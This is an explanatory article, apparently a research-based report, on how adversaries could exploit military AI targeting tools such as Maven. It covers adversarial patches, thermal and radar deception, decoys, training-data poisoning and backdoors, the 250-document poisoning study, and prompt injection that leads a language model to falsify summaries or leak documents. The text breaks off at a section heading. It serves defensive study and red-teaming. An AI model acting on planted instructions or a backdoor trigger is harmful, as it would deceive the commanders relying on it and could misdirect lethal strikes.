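# How Adversaries Can Exploit Military AI Systems, and What Secrecy, Red-Teaming and Secure Design Can Do About It

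## What is a military AI decision tool, and what does it mean to exploit one?

A military AI decision tool, which armed forces also call a decision-support system, is software that gives a commander or analyst information or recommendations to act on, such as a box around a possible missile launcher in a satellite image, a ranked list of targets, a summary of the night's intelligence reports, or a proposed course of action. A person, not the tool, then decides whether to order a strike, and an enemy hopes to influence that decision. Exploiting the tool means turning it to the enemy's advantage by giving it misleading inputs, corrupting its training data, stealing it, or stopping it from working when its users need it most.

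The best documented example is the Maven Smart System, which the American software company Palantir builds for the US Department of Defense. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 Pentagon effort to have software pick out objects in drone video, because cameras over Iraq and Afghanistan had recorded far more than analysts could watch. Google worked on the project first and withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Much of what outsiders know about the present system comes from CSIS, a Washington institute, whose *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* draws on public demonstrations and unpublished Palantir documents. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September.

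### From sensor to order

When a drone photographs a missile launcher, the image enters Maven alongside radar returns, intercepted signals and written reports. The version that US Central Command ran in 2024 drew on 179 data sources. A computer-vision model scans the image and draws a yellow box around whatever it classes as a launcher. An analyst then confirms or rejects the label. If the analyst confirms it, a recommendation algorithm ranks the aircraft or batteries that could hit the launcher, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. An officer picks one and gives the order from the same screen. After the strike, sensors monitor the site to assess the damage, according to CSIS.

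Many targets are chosen through a slower process. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes it, following an account by Shashank Joshi of The Economist. A commander first asks for options. An intelligence directorate then builds a database of thousands of possible targets and "no strike" lists of places such as schools. A weapons specialist matches targets with munitions, and a lawyer advises on the consequences. Planners turn the database into a war plan, which an operations staff uses to write orders for individual units. US policy still requires a human to select every target.

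Maven shortens the stages in between. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said this work used to run through eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. According to an assessment quoted by CSIS, a cell of about 20 people using Maven in the 2023 and 2024 Scarlet Dragon exercises matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war.

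The old handovers were slow, but each one gave another person a chance to check the target. With fewer handovers, a false entry at the start is more likely to survive to the end. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US campaign against Iran, an American missile struck a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people. The building had once belonged to the military base next door. A fence went up between them some time between 2013 and 2016, and the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change, Defense One reported. It is unclear whether AI contributed, and officials blamed human error, according to Klare (2026) in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Nobody has suggested that Iran tampered with anything, but a single wrong record got past every later check, and an attacker able to plant such a record would have needed to do nothing more.

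### Models that recognise and models that write

Maven contains two kinds of learned system, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules programmers wrote. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology calls the two kinds predictive and generative AI in the current edition of AI 100-2, its taxonomy of attacks on such software (NIST, 2025).

A predictive model sorts or scores what it receives. The vision model can be written as *f*(*x*; *w*), where *x* is an image and *w* is the weights, the numbers that determine which label, such as "launcher", the model gives each image. To set the weights, engineers gather a set of images, *D*, that people have already labelled, and run them through the model. A formula called the loss measures how far the model's answers are from the labels, and the training program adjusts *w* slightly to reduce the loss,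 repeating this until the answers are good enough. Engineers then fix the weights and run the model on new images, which is called inference. The finished model relies on weights that tend to give the right answer on images resembling those in *D*, and no line of its code defines a launcher.

A large language model works on the same principle. Its developers train it on huge amounts of text to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, and then refine it with example answers and human ratings. A Pentagon spokesperson said in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* that such models in Maven search libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries or possible courses of action. They also let analysts ask questions in ordinary English. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, has said that they can take in thousands of detections from the vision models and find patterns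 over time.

At inference, a language model often receives one long text containing the developer's standing instructions, the user's question, and any documents that the surrounding software has fetched to help with the answer. The documents shape the answer without changing the model's weights, so whoever wrote them has some influence over it.

### The campaign against Iran

The US air and missile campaign that began on 28 February 2026, Operation Epic Fury, gave the public its first detailed look at such a tool in a large war. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), drawing on Central Command, reported that American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 in the first six days. Klare reported that a White House accounting of 8 April put the total at more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, a number Stanley has since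 repeated. That is an average of about 340 a day. These figures all come from the US government, and they count targets that American forces struck while using Maven, not targets that software selected.

How much the software added is less clear. CSIS describes the first day as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, called the assault nearly double the scale of the opening of the Iraq war in 2003, when Maven did not exist. The two comparisons can hardly refer to the same quantity. Perhaps the tenfold figure describes how much a staff of a given size can process, as the Scarlet Dragon result suggests.

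Anthropic's language model Claude ran inside Maven during the campaign, but accounts of its role conflict. The Washington Post, citing three people familiar with the system, reported that Maven provided real-time targeting and prioritised targets; OODA Loop's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to U.S. campaign in Iran* carries part of that report. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, which also relays the Post, adds that the system suggested hundreds of targets and issued precise coordinates. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) attributes more to Claude itself, stating that Central Command used it through Maven to generate and prioritise the first thousand targets.

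Defense One disputes that picture. Maven could fuse data and assess damage before anyone added a language model, and by Defense One's account Claude doesn't recommend targets directly, but helps other modules work together and gives the operator a simpler way to use them. The history supports this reading. However, an anonymous official told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of the gain from computer vision, which would be a large improvement for an interface alone. Even a model that only sorts and summarises affects what an officer sees first.

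US forces also used Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, in striking over 2,000 targets in 96 hours, according to a written declaration by Stanley reported in Middle East Eye's *US used Musk’s Grok AI to deploy 2,000 munitions during Iran war* (2026). The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to give up contract terms against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reports that by September, according to the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, Maven's work had moved to other models "months ago" and its users had Grok and newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT. The department has now stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to a BBC report carried by Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). An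 enemy who had spent a year studying Claude's weaknesses would have had to start again, at least in part.

### What an enemy may want

Security specialists classify an attack by the property it damages. Confidentiality fails when secrets leak, integrity fails when the system gives wrong output that suits the attacker, and availability fails when users cannot get timely answers. NIST uses the same scheme but calls confidentiality "privacy". For generative models, NIST adds a fourth attacker's aim, misuse, which means getting around the limits the owner has placed on the model.

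Most of an enemy's obvious military aims concern integrity. An enemy may want to hide something, for example by making software mistake an explosive device for a rock, or to cause a wrong strike, for example by making a weapon system mistake friendly combat vehicles for hostile ones. Alhajjar (2022) imagines both cases in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an essay for a NATO air power centre. Shaza Arif, writing in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, describes a sonar classifier that can't tell friendly ships from hostile ones because its training was corrupted, and warns that tampered data can also impair systems that combine data from several sources. Both writers describe possibilities rather than cases from a war.

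Theft is an attack on confidentiality. An enemy may steal a model's weights, its training data, or the secret documents that a language model can access. Any of these could reveal what the force knows and what it has failed to notice.

An attacker can make an AI system unavailable by cutting a cable, but can also slow it down through its inputs. Researchers have built inputs that make a model use abnormal amounts of energy and time, and a sentence hidden in a document can make a language model do a long, useless task. Delay would hurt because the Pentagon is already short of computing power that meets its security rules. Breaking Defense reported that Maven's users went through about 20 billion tokens in one day during the Iran campaign. By its estimate of civilian use, that is as much as some 80,000 very heavy users consume.

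The NIST scheme has no separate category for destroying trust, though this aim may take the least effort to achieve. Kane and Chaudhry observe that operators in the field bypass systems they do not trust. An unused tool is as useless as one that has crashed. An enemy might therefore gain from a deception even if the other side discovers it, provided that the discovery makes analysts doubt the tool's many correct detections.

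### Routes into the chain

Each route of attack needs control over something different.

| Stage | Route of attack | What the attacker must control | Property at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Evasion | The scene or signal that the sensor records | Integrity |
| Building the model | Poisoning, backdoors | Some of the training data, or a supplier's model or code | Integrity, availability |
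| Reading and summarising | Prompt injection, poisoned sources | A document that the tool will read | All three |
| Answering queries | Model extraction | An account or interface that accepts queries | Confidentiality |
| Storage, display, orders | Conventional hacking | A server, network or user account | All three |

In an evasion attack, the attacker adds an alteration *δ* to the input *x* so that *f*(*x* + *δ*; *w*) gives the wrong label. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Often a person looking at the same scene would notice nothing odd. Outside the laboratory, *δ* has to be something physical, such as stickers on a road sign, and it has to keep working as the distance, angle and light change.

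Poisoning changes *D*, and through *D* the weights. It may degrade the model overall or only on a few chosen inputs. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears when an input contains a particular trigger. The attacker usually has to plant poisoned data in *D* and later get the trigger into the trained model's input, but an attacker who supplies the model or its training code does not need to plant data.

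In prompt injection, an attacker puts text into a report, web page or message that a language model reads, and the model treats the text as an instruction. The instruction can make the model summarise its sources falsely, hide one of them, or pass on information it has access to. In model extraction, the attacker sends a model many queries and studies the answers to copy its behaviour or recover its secrets. Training a new model on another's answers is called distillation. Research that NIST cites found that extraction cannot produce an exact copy, but the attacker may only need a different model that performs about as well, often to prepare for an evasion attack.

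An attacker can cause any of these harms through conventional hacking, which means breaking into the computers around the model. The table has no row for the officer who approves the strike because an attacker influences that officer through the tool's output, using whichever method is available.

Real attackers tend to use easy methods. In a study described by NIST, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector for fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain. The fraudsters had cropped, masked or blurred the images, without using optimisation. An army has more resources than a fraudster, but no more reason to use a difficult method where a simple one works.

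### What the attacker knows

An attacker with white-box access knows the model's weights, and usually its structure and training data as well. The attacker can therefore calculate how changing each pixel affects the output and search directly for the most damaging change. An attacker with black-box access can at most send inputs and see outputs, and so has to rely on trial and error, but recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to find an evasion. Researchers call everything in between gray-box access, such as when the attacker knows the model's structure but not its weights.

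NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical because they use interfaces open to ordinary customers. That reasoning applies to a commercial web service, but much less to a targeting tool on a classified network, which an enemy may be unable to query without first breaking in.

Transfer can make up for some of that, because an attack built on one model often works on another, apparently because models trained for the same task draw similar boundaries between categories. The attacker therefore trains a substitute, develops a white-box attack against it, and uses the result on the real target. Some published methods never query the target. Success depends on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the substitute is, and the attacker may learn whether the attack works only by trying it in the field. The language models in Maven have ready-made substitutes, since anyone can buy access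 to ChatGPT or Grok. The Pentagon uses versions tuned for military work, and how well attacks developed on the public versions would work on them is an open question.

### Why a learned weakness is not a bug

An ordinary software flaw is a mistake in particular lines of code. A programmer can find the lines, correct them, and check that the old attack now fails. An adversarial example instead exploits the patterns that the model learned to associate with a launcher. The code runs as intended, and the security logs record nothing unusual, because a real sensor has delivered a genuine picture of a real scene. The learned association is spread across many weights, which no auditor can read like source code. A backdoor can go unnoticed in the weights for the same reason.

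Repair is also different. Developers can retrain a model on correctly labeled adversarial examples, which makes it more resistant but usually less accurate on ordinary images. They cannot prove that the repair is complete. Much of modern cryptography has been mathematically proven secure under stated conditions, but NIST points out that the widely used learning algorithms have no equivalent proof. Defenders adopt measures that appear to work, and a new attack may later defeat them.

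Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which a website visitor types a database command into a box meant for something like a name, and the database runs it. Programmers learned to prevent this by sending commands and data separately. A language model receives both as one text, and NIST found that no defence available in 2025 gave full protection.

The two kinds of weakness are different, but they depend on each other. A spy who copies a model's weights from a badly guarded server exploits an ordinary security weakness and gains white-box access, which helps in attacking the model itself.

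Armed forces have three main safeguards against exploitation. Security classification restricts by law who may know how the tool works and where it fails. A red team, a friendly team that plays the adversary, attacks the tool to find its weaknesses before a real adversary does. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has a programme called SABER for this purpose. Security by design builds protection in from the first specification, for example by limiting what a language model can do after it has read text from an untrusted source. Testing and careful design take time, but the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires adoption of new frontier models within 30 days of release, as Kane and Chaudhry report.

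## How can an adversary mislead the tool through what its sensors record?

An enemy can try to hide a launcher from a tool like Maven without breaking into a network. Because the enemy owns the launcher and often holds the ground around it, it can change what the camera, radar or radio receiver picks up. Alhajjar points out that armies most want to send AI systems into enemy-held areas, because those are the riskiest places for soldiers, and that the enemy has the most control over the surroundings there. The enemy may aim for a false negative, where the tool misses something real, or a false positive, where it reports something that is not there.

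### Why a small change can flip the answer

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains how tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a wrong output. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results, and reports a launcher if the total is above zero. The image has 10,000 pixels with values between 0 and 1, and every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. An attacker who knows the weights lowers a pixel by 0.01 where its weight is positive and raises it by 0.01 where its weight is negative. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, but 10,000 of them lower it by 10. An image that scored 6 now scores −4, so the classifier no longer reports a launcher.

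In general, changing *n* inputs by *ε* each can shift the score by *εmn*, where *m* is the average size of the weights. The shift grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel changes too little to notice. Ordinary camera noise of the same size would typically move the score in this example by only about 0.1, a hundredth of the attacker's shift, because random changes mostly cancel out.

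A neural network has many layers of weights, so the attacker cannot simply read off which way to push each pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues used the gradient instead:

*x′* = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇*L*)

*L* is the loss that engineers use in training. The gradient ∇*L* shows how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter, and its sign shows only whether the loss rises or falls. The attack increases the loss by changing the image rather than the weights, and a computer can work out the change in one quick calculation.

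With *ε* at 0.25, which leaves handwritten digits easy for a person to read, the method made one network misread 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers. A network of the same kind that had been trained on altered images misread 17.9%.

The sum of many small pushes is a useful intuition, and the formula does produce adversarial examples, but it is less certain that this arithmetic explains the weakness of deep networks. The explanation assumes that a network behaves almost like the simple classifier near any one image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found the opposite, with the network's response bending more along the attack's direction than along a random one.

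### From pixels to paint

The formula alters every pixel after the camera has taken the picture. An enemy who could do that would already be inside the other side's network and could do more damage in other ways. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) therefore assumed that the attacker has to change physical objects or signals.

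The usual physical method is the adversarial patch, a printed pattern that greatly changes a small part of the scene, whereas the formula slightly changes the whole image. A computer pastes a trial pattern into many pictures, measures the detector's average confidence score for the presence of a vehicle, and adjusts the pattern to lower it. The pictures vary in angle, size and lighting so that the pattern does not depend on one view.

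Physical limits leave the attacker much less freedom in practice. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) lists three: a printer can reproduce only some colours, a vehicle has limited flat surface, and a camera high above it cannot record fine detail. If each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, a two-metre roof decal is only about 36 pixels wide in the image. The camera averages any texture finer than a pixel before the image reaches the model.

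The enemy also has to print one pattern before knowing where the drone will be. Shrestha and colleagues measured how much this weakens the attack, using a segmentation model, which labels every pixel of an image as vehicle, road and so on. For each of 24 simulated images, they computed a separate decal and tested it on that same image. With no limits on colour or detail, these decals removed 47% of the vehicle pixels outside the decal from the model's output. A single unrestricted decal used for every vehicle and view removed 6.5%, and a printable one removed 3%. Pictures of a whole truck vanishing beneath a small sticker may therefore show a sticker that works only in that picture.

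An adversary needs different materials to mislead other sensors. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) explains that a thermal camera records the heat objects give off, so a pattern of printed colours does not work against it. Against imaging radar, an adversary can use a corner reflector, a cheap metal shape that sends the radar's pulse straight back. A reflector one foot wide can look as bright to the radar as a 500-square-metre target.

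Zhang and colleagues simulated such reflectors on military vehicles in radar images. They scored the detector by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well it both finds objects and names them correctly. Reflectors placed on the vehicles cut the score from 57 to 32, but reflectors scattered at random had no effect. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors brought the score back up to 56. The bright spots might also prompt the other side to send a camera for a closer look.

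An enemy with a transmitter can also add noise or false objects to the radar picture. This is ordinary electronic warfare, and it could mislead a human analyst as easily as a model. It requires the enemy to track the radar accurately. Zhang and colleagues left its effectiveness to a separate study.

### The Marines and the cardboard box

An attacker can sometimes fool a detection system without any computation. *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, published by Task & Purpose, retells a test described in *Four Battlegrounds*, a book by the defence analyst Paul Scharre. The DARPA system being tested was meant to warn a squad when people approached. Marines spent six days walking around in front of the sensor to supply training data. On the seventh day Phil Root, a DARPA official, challenged them to touch the robot without being detected, and all eight managed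 it. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a fir tree in front of him.

The model had learned to recognize people walking, and nothing in its training data resembled a somersault or a moving box. This is an example of distributional shift, in which the inputs a model receives in use differ from those it was trained on. The Marines had no access to the model's weights and did not need it, because they had a day to experiment and a fair idea of what the sensor had recorded all week.

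The story is weaker evidence about detectors in general. It concerns one prototype at close range and comes from one witness, since the version in WashU's *The AI Battlefield* (2023) also relies on Scharre's book. Neither account reports the detector's ordinary error rate or whether a few days of retraining on boxes and branches would have solved the problem. A human sentry would have heard the giggling, so the disguises would help only where nobody is watching alongside the machine. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the test did not indicate what AI could do in 2023.

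### What decoys do to the numbers

With a decoy, the enemy tries to cause a false positive. Suppose an enemy has 50 real launchers and sets out 150 dummies. The model detects 95% of the launchers and mistakes 80% of the dummies for launchers. On average it reports 47.5 real launchers and 120 false ones, so the share of its detections that are real is

47.5 / (47.5 + 120) ≈ 28%.

A staff that struck 50 of these detections at random would hit about 14 launchers and waste about 36 weapons. The model still finds 95% of the real launchers, as it did before the dummies appeared, so a test that measured only that rate would miss the problem. For 90% of the detections to be real, the model could mistake no more than about 3.5% of the dummies for launchers.

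Decoys also take up analysts' time. In the scenario that Zhang and colleagues studied, analysts confirm every positive detection, and enough false ones would keep them busy until the force gave up on the AI system. However, the study left decoys to future work, and its sceptical conclusions cover only attempts to hide things. It does note that every decoy the analysts recognise becomes a training example. That helps the defender if the decoys have some visible flaw. If a decoy looks right even to an analyst, more pictures from the same camera will not help much, and the defender needs a different kind of sensor.

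### RAND's Jeep in the desert

To test patches outdoors, Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep Wrangler around a remote property while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet. They put patches on the Jeep and on the ground along its route. Three detectors, each trained on a different set of overhead images, processed the video. The team favored the attacker by designing the patches with full knowledge of the detectors.

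When the team pasted the patches into images digitally, detection rates fell almost to zero. Outdoors, the patches worked only up to about 100 feet. At that height a detector might, for example, report the Jeep as two separate objects, but above it the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Zhang and colleagues extrapolated to the distances at which military aircraft operate and concluded that a patch might have to be as large as a football field, which is too large to use on anything that moves.

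They also argued that even if a patch worked in 99% of video frames, a camera recording 30 frames a second would detect the vehicle once every 100 frames, or every 3.3 seconds, and good software could join those detections into a track. This calculation assumes that errors in different frames are unrelated, but consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next. The detections would more likely come in clusters, for instance when the vehicle turns, with longer gaps between them.

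The detectors were not ideal either. Two were trained on satellite images of towns rather than deserts. None had a category for Jeeps, and one often labeled the Jeep a building. All three could still locate it in most frames when no patch was present, which is what the test required.

The study's best-known conclusion is that an enemy often has cheaper and more effective options than adversarial attacks. For hiding vehicles this is a judgement, since the team did not test a patch against a camouflage net. They did make such a comparison for sound, using software that identifies speakers in recordings of Mandarin:

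| Change to the recording | Speakers identified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Adversarial noise | 70% |
| Ordinary static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

The crude methods worked far better, but the comparison was a little unfair, because the adversarial noise came from an attack designed for transcription software and the test was of speaker identification. That attack also failed when the team sent the recording by radio.

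Later experiments supply part of the missing comparison for vehicles. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) pasted patches onto car roofs in aerial images. An optimised pattern cut the detector's mean average precision from 56 to 6, but a random pattern of the same size cut it to 20. Shrestha and colleagues similarly found in simulation that between half and nine-tenths of their decals' apparent success against object detectors came simply from having an object on the roof. An enemy could presumably get much of the same effect by covering the roof with a tarpaulin.

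### Distance, angle, weather and motion

Woo and Lee also report results for real cars, filmed from a building at about 40 metres and from a drone at about 60. They credit these results to a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so the footage may be several years old. The attacker knew everything about the detector, YOLOv3, which was an old model. With a printed sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roof, the detector's confidence that a car was present fell to between 20% and 75% of its normal level. This is a large effect, but it doesn't show how many cars the detector missed, because a detector draws a box whenever its confidence passes a threshold, and a weakened score may still pass.

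Motion made only a modest difference. In the street scenes, confidence fell to 29–34% of normal for moving cars and 20–29% for parked ones. Placement mattered more, but digital tests did not predict which layout would work best on a real street. In those tests, the best layout was a set of printed strips on the ground around the car, which cut confidence by 86%. On the real street, the strips did worse than the roof sheet, probably because a small error in laying them, or a change of viewpoint, alters how they line up with the car.

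Simulations by Shrestha and colleagues show the effect of height and angle most clearly. Against one segmentation model whose weights the attacker knew, a roof decal viewed from almost directly overhead succeeded 69% of the time at 19 to 30 metres, 18% at 30 to 40 metres, and 4% at 50 to 63 metres. Averaged over all heights, the decal succeeded 29% of the time when viewed within 10 degrees of vertical and never beyond 60 degrees. The time of day mattered much less. Against four object detectors, which draw boxes around objects rather than label pixels, the optimised decals did at most 2.6 percentage points better than a plain decal of the same size.

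They then printed the decal, put it on die-cast model vehicles, and photographed them from distances that matched the simulated heights. The decal failed in all 21 usable pairs of photographs. The simulation had predicted a 12% success rate, and with so few trials, a true rate as high as 13% could still produce no successes. The test therefore can't distinguish a printed decal that never works from one that works about as often as predicted.

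Height affects how well a patch works because it changes how much ground each pixel covers. A better lens can therefore restore the patch's effect along with the rest of the detail, and a camera in a high-flying aircraft may record a roof as sharply as a cheap drone's camera does at 40 metres. Zhang and colleagues advise defenders to process each image at several sizes and combine the results, since a patch that works at one scale is unlikely to work at all of them.

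The highest success rates outdoors come from attacks on thermal imaging at very short range. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) fixed 36 small squares of aerogel, a light insulating material, inside an ordinary coat. The coat looked normal to the eye, but the squares appeared as a pattern of cold patches on a thermal camera. The detector missed 80% of the people wearing the coat indoors and 77% outdoors. It missed 27% and 23% when the squares were in random positions, and 7% and 8% when people wore ordinary clothing.

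In these tests the camera was three, five or seven metres away, and the effect dropped quickly beyond eight. Fog made little difference, with success still at 75%. Hot weather weakened the attack, because above about 30°C the insulated squares are nearly as warm as the wearer and the pattern fades. Crossing the arms covered part of the pattern and reduced success by about 20 percentage points. The attack also depended on knowing the detector, and it worked less well on models it was not designed for. A soldier at night cannot control the temperature or keep both arms at his sides, so 77% is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of success in the field.

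Training a patch for bad weather does not necessarily make it more robust. When Woo and Lee added simulated rain, snow and fog to the images they used to design their patches, the patches lowered the detector's confidence less, even on images with bad weather.

### Whether a second sensor helps

Tools like Maven combine several kinds of data, which Zhang and colleagues considered one of the best protections against adversarial attacks. As of 2022, they wrote, these attacks worked on only one type of sensor at a time. For example, a printed patch that fools a camera does not affect radar.

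Researchers have since designed attacks that target visible and infrared cameras together. *MEC-Patch* (Huang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) is based on the law that governs how much heat a surface radiates, *j* = *εσT*⁴, where *T* is the temperature, *σ* is a constant, and *ε* is now the emissivity, a property of the material. Polished aluminium has an emissivity of about 0.15 and some ceramics about 0.9, so at any given temperature the ceramic radiates about six times as much heat. A mosaic of such materials therefore keeps its thermal pattern as the weather changes, and coloured coatings add a second pattern for the visible-light camera.

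The mosaic succeeded in 64–86% of cases on standard sets of drone and street images. In simulated snow, desert and night scenes it succeeded in 54–59%, compared with 15–21% for an earlier method. All of these results come from simulation. The model also assumes that emitted heat matters much more than reflected heat, but polished metal reflects its surroundings well. If the surroundings are almost as warm as the vehicle, much of the contrast could disappear.

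A detector that merges visible and thermal images relies on an object appearing at the same place in both. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) describes an attack that camouflages a vehicle in the visible image and shifts its heat signature to one side, so that the two no longer match. The attack exploits the merging step, which adds a weakness that neither camera has on its own.

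Both attacks target cameras that view the same surface from the same direction. Deceiving a camera and a radar together, or a camera and a radio receiver, would be harder, so the case for combining sensors is strongest for those pairs.

The benefit of a second sensor also depends on how the tool combines the two. If the tool reports a launcher only when both sensors agree, the enemy can hide one by defeating either sensor. If one sensor is enough, the enemy has to defeat both to hide a launcher, but can pass off a dummy by deceiving only one. In the decoy example, suppose a second, independent sensor confirms 90% of the detected launchers and 30% of the dummies. Requiring agreement leaves about 43 launchers and 36 dummies, which raises the share of real launchers from 28% to 54%. It also raises the number of missed launchers from two or three to about seven. If the enemy puts heaters and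 reflectors in the dummies, the two sensors will tend to make the same mistakes, and the gain will shrink.

Badly designed fusion can fail without any enemy. Zhang and colleagues examined the 2018 accident in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The car carried a camera, radar and a laser scanner. In the last 5.6 seconds, its software reclassified her at least six times and discarded the record of her earlier positions each time, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Two of the three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too. Zhang and colleagues recommend tracking an object even while its label is in doubt. This would also make it harder for a patch to hide a vehicle by briefly confusing the detector.

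### Evidence from war

*SABER*, DARPA's description of its red-team programme, states that such attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) notes that ordinary cyberattacks on an AI system are often more practical than mathematical ones, if the attacker can get into the network.

Both armies in Ukraine have used decoys and camouflage, but a missile that hits a wooden launcher proves only that a person or a machine took it for a real one. An analyst may have chosen the target from a photograph without using software. To show that a decoy deceived a recognition model, an investigator would need the model's output for that scene and evidence that the output influenced the strike. The army that owns the model has every reason to keep both secret, and the army that built the decoy cannot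 see them. Claims that a particular net or dummy defeats enemy AI are therefore hard to check, and the lack of public proof is a poor guide to how often it happens.

The same secrecy makes it difficult for the attacker to learn from experience. When a vehicle survives, the attacker can't easily tell whether the patch worked, cloud hid the vehicle, or the defender had more urgent targets. The defender has a similar problem, because a successful disguise leaves no detection to investigate. Zhang and colleagues estimate that once a force knows about an attack, engineers need days to weeks to develop a countermeasure and only hours to send out new software. How long the force takes to notice the attack depends on spot checks, statistical alerts and luck.

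## How can an adversary corrupt what the tool learns from and reads?

Outside material enters a tool like Maven through its training data, through other people's models, labels and code that developers build on, and through the new documents a language model reads whenever an analyst asks it a question. Training data is exposed because engineers who discover that a disguise has fooled a detector collect pictures of the disguise and retrain the model on them. An enemy who can influence those pictures can change the model's weights, and the change affects how it processes every later image.

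### Degrading a model, or planting a backdoor

An attacker who corrupts enough training examples can lower a model's overall accuracy. Developers usually notice the drop when they test the model on images they have set aside. The attack delays them, but they are unlikely to field the bad model without knowing it.

A backdoor is harder to notice. Suppose an attacker slips a few hundred pictures of launchers with a white diagonal stripe into the training set, all labelled "truck". Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on those pictures until the model treats the stripe as a sign of a truck. No other picture contains the stripe, so the rest of the data doesn't correct this. In wartime, the enemy paints the stripe on its real launchers so that the tool labels them as trucks.

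Ordinary accuracy tests miss this for a simple reason. If *a* is the model's accuracy on normal images, *b* its accuracy on images with the trigger, and *q* the share of test images that contain the trigger, then

measured accuracy = (1 − *q*)*a* + *qb*.

If no test image contains the backdoor's trigger, such as a stripe, the test measures only the model's accuracy on ordinary images, however badly it does on images with the trigger. Even if one test image in 10,000 had the stripe and the model got every such image wrong, measured accuracy would fall by only about 0.01 percentage points, which is too little to stand out. To find the backdoor, testers would have to guess the trigger, and cryptographers have proved that certain backdoors can escape any feasible test.

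### The 250-document study

Language models learn mostly from text that programs collect from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would mean planting an enormous number of pages. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), by a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights), and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set.

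Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random gibberish. The team wanted the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. They chose this harmless behaviour because they could measure it without further training. They used perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger already meant the text was visibly broken.

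The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data. The likely explanation is that clean text rarely contains the trigger, so adding more does little to weaken what the model learned from the poisoned documents, and that larger models learn from fewer examples.

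Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, when developers train a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. They taught one model to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Success depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German slowly weakened as the model trained on more clean text.

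A backdoor that turned a summary into gibberish would alert the analyst at once, so a useful military backdoor would have to do much more. It might need to recognise reports about one missile brigade, however they were worded, and summarise them fluently but falsely. It would also have to survive the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant, and perhaps another round on military text. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoor would survive realistic fine-tuning, and they left open whether complex behaviour needs more poisoned documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also notes that their result does not prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model leak data.

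### Follow-up work in 2026

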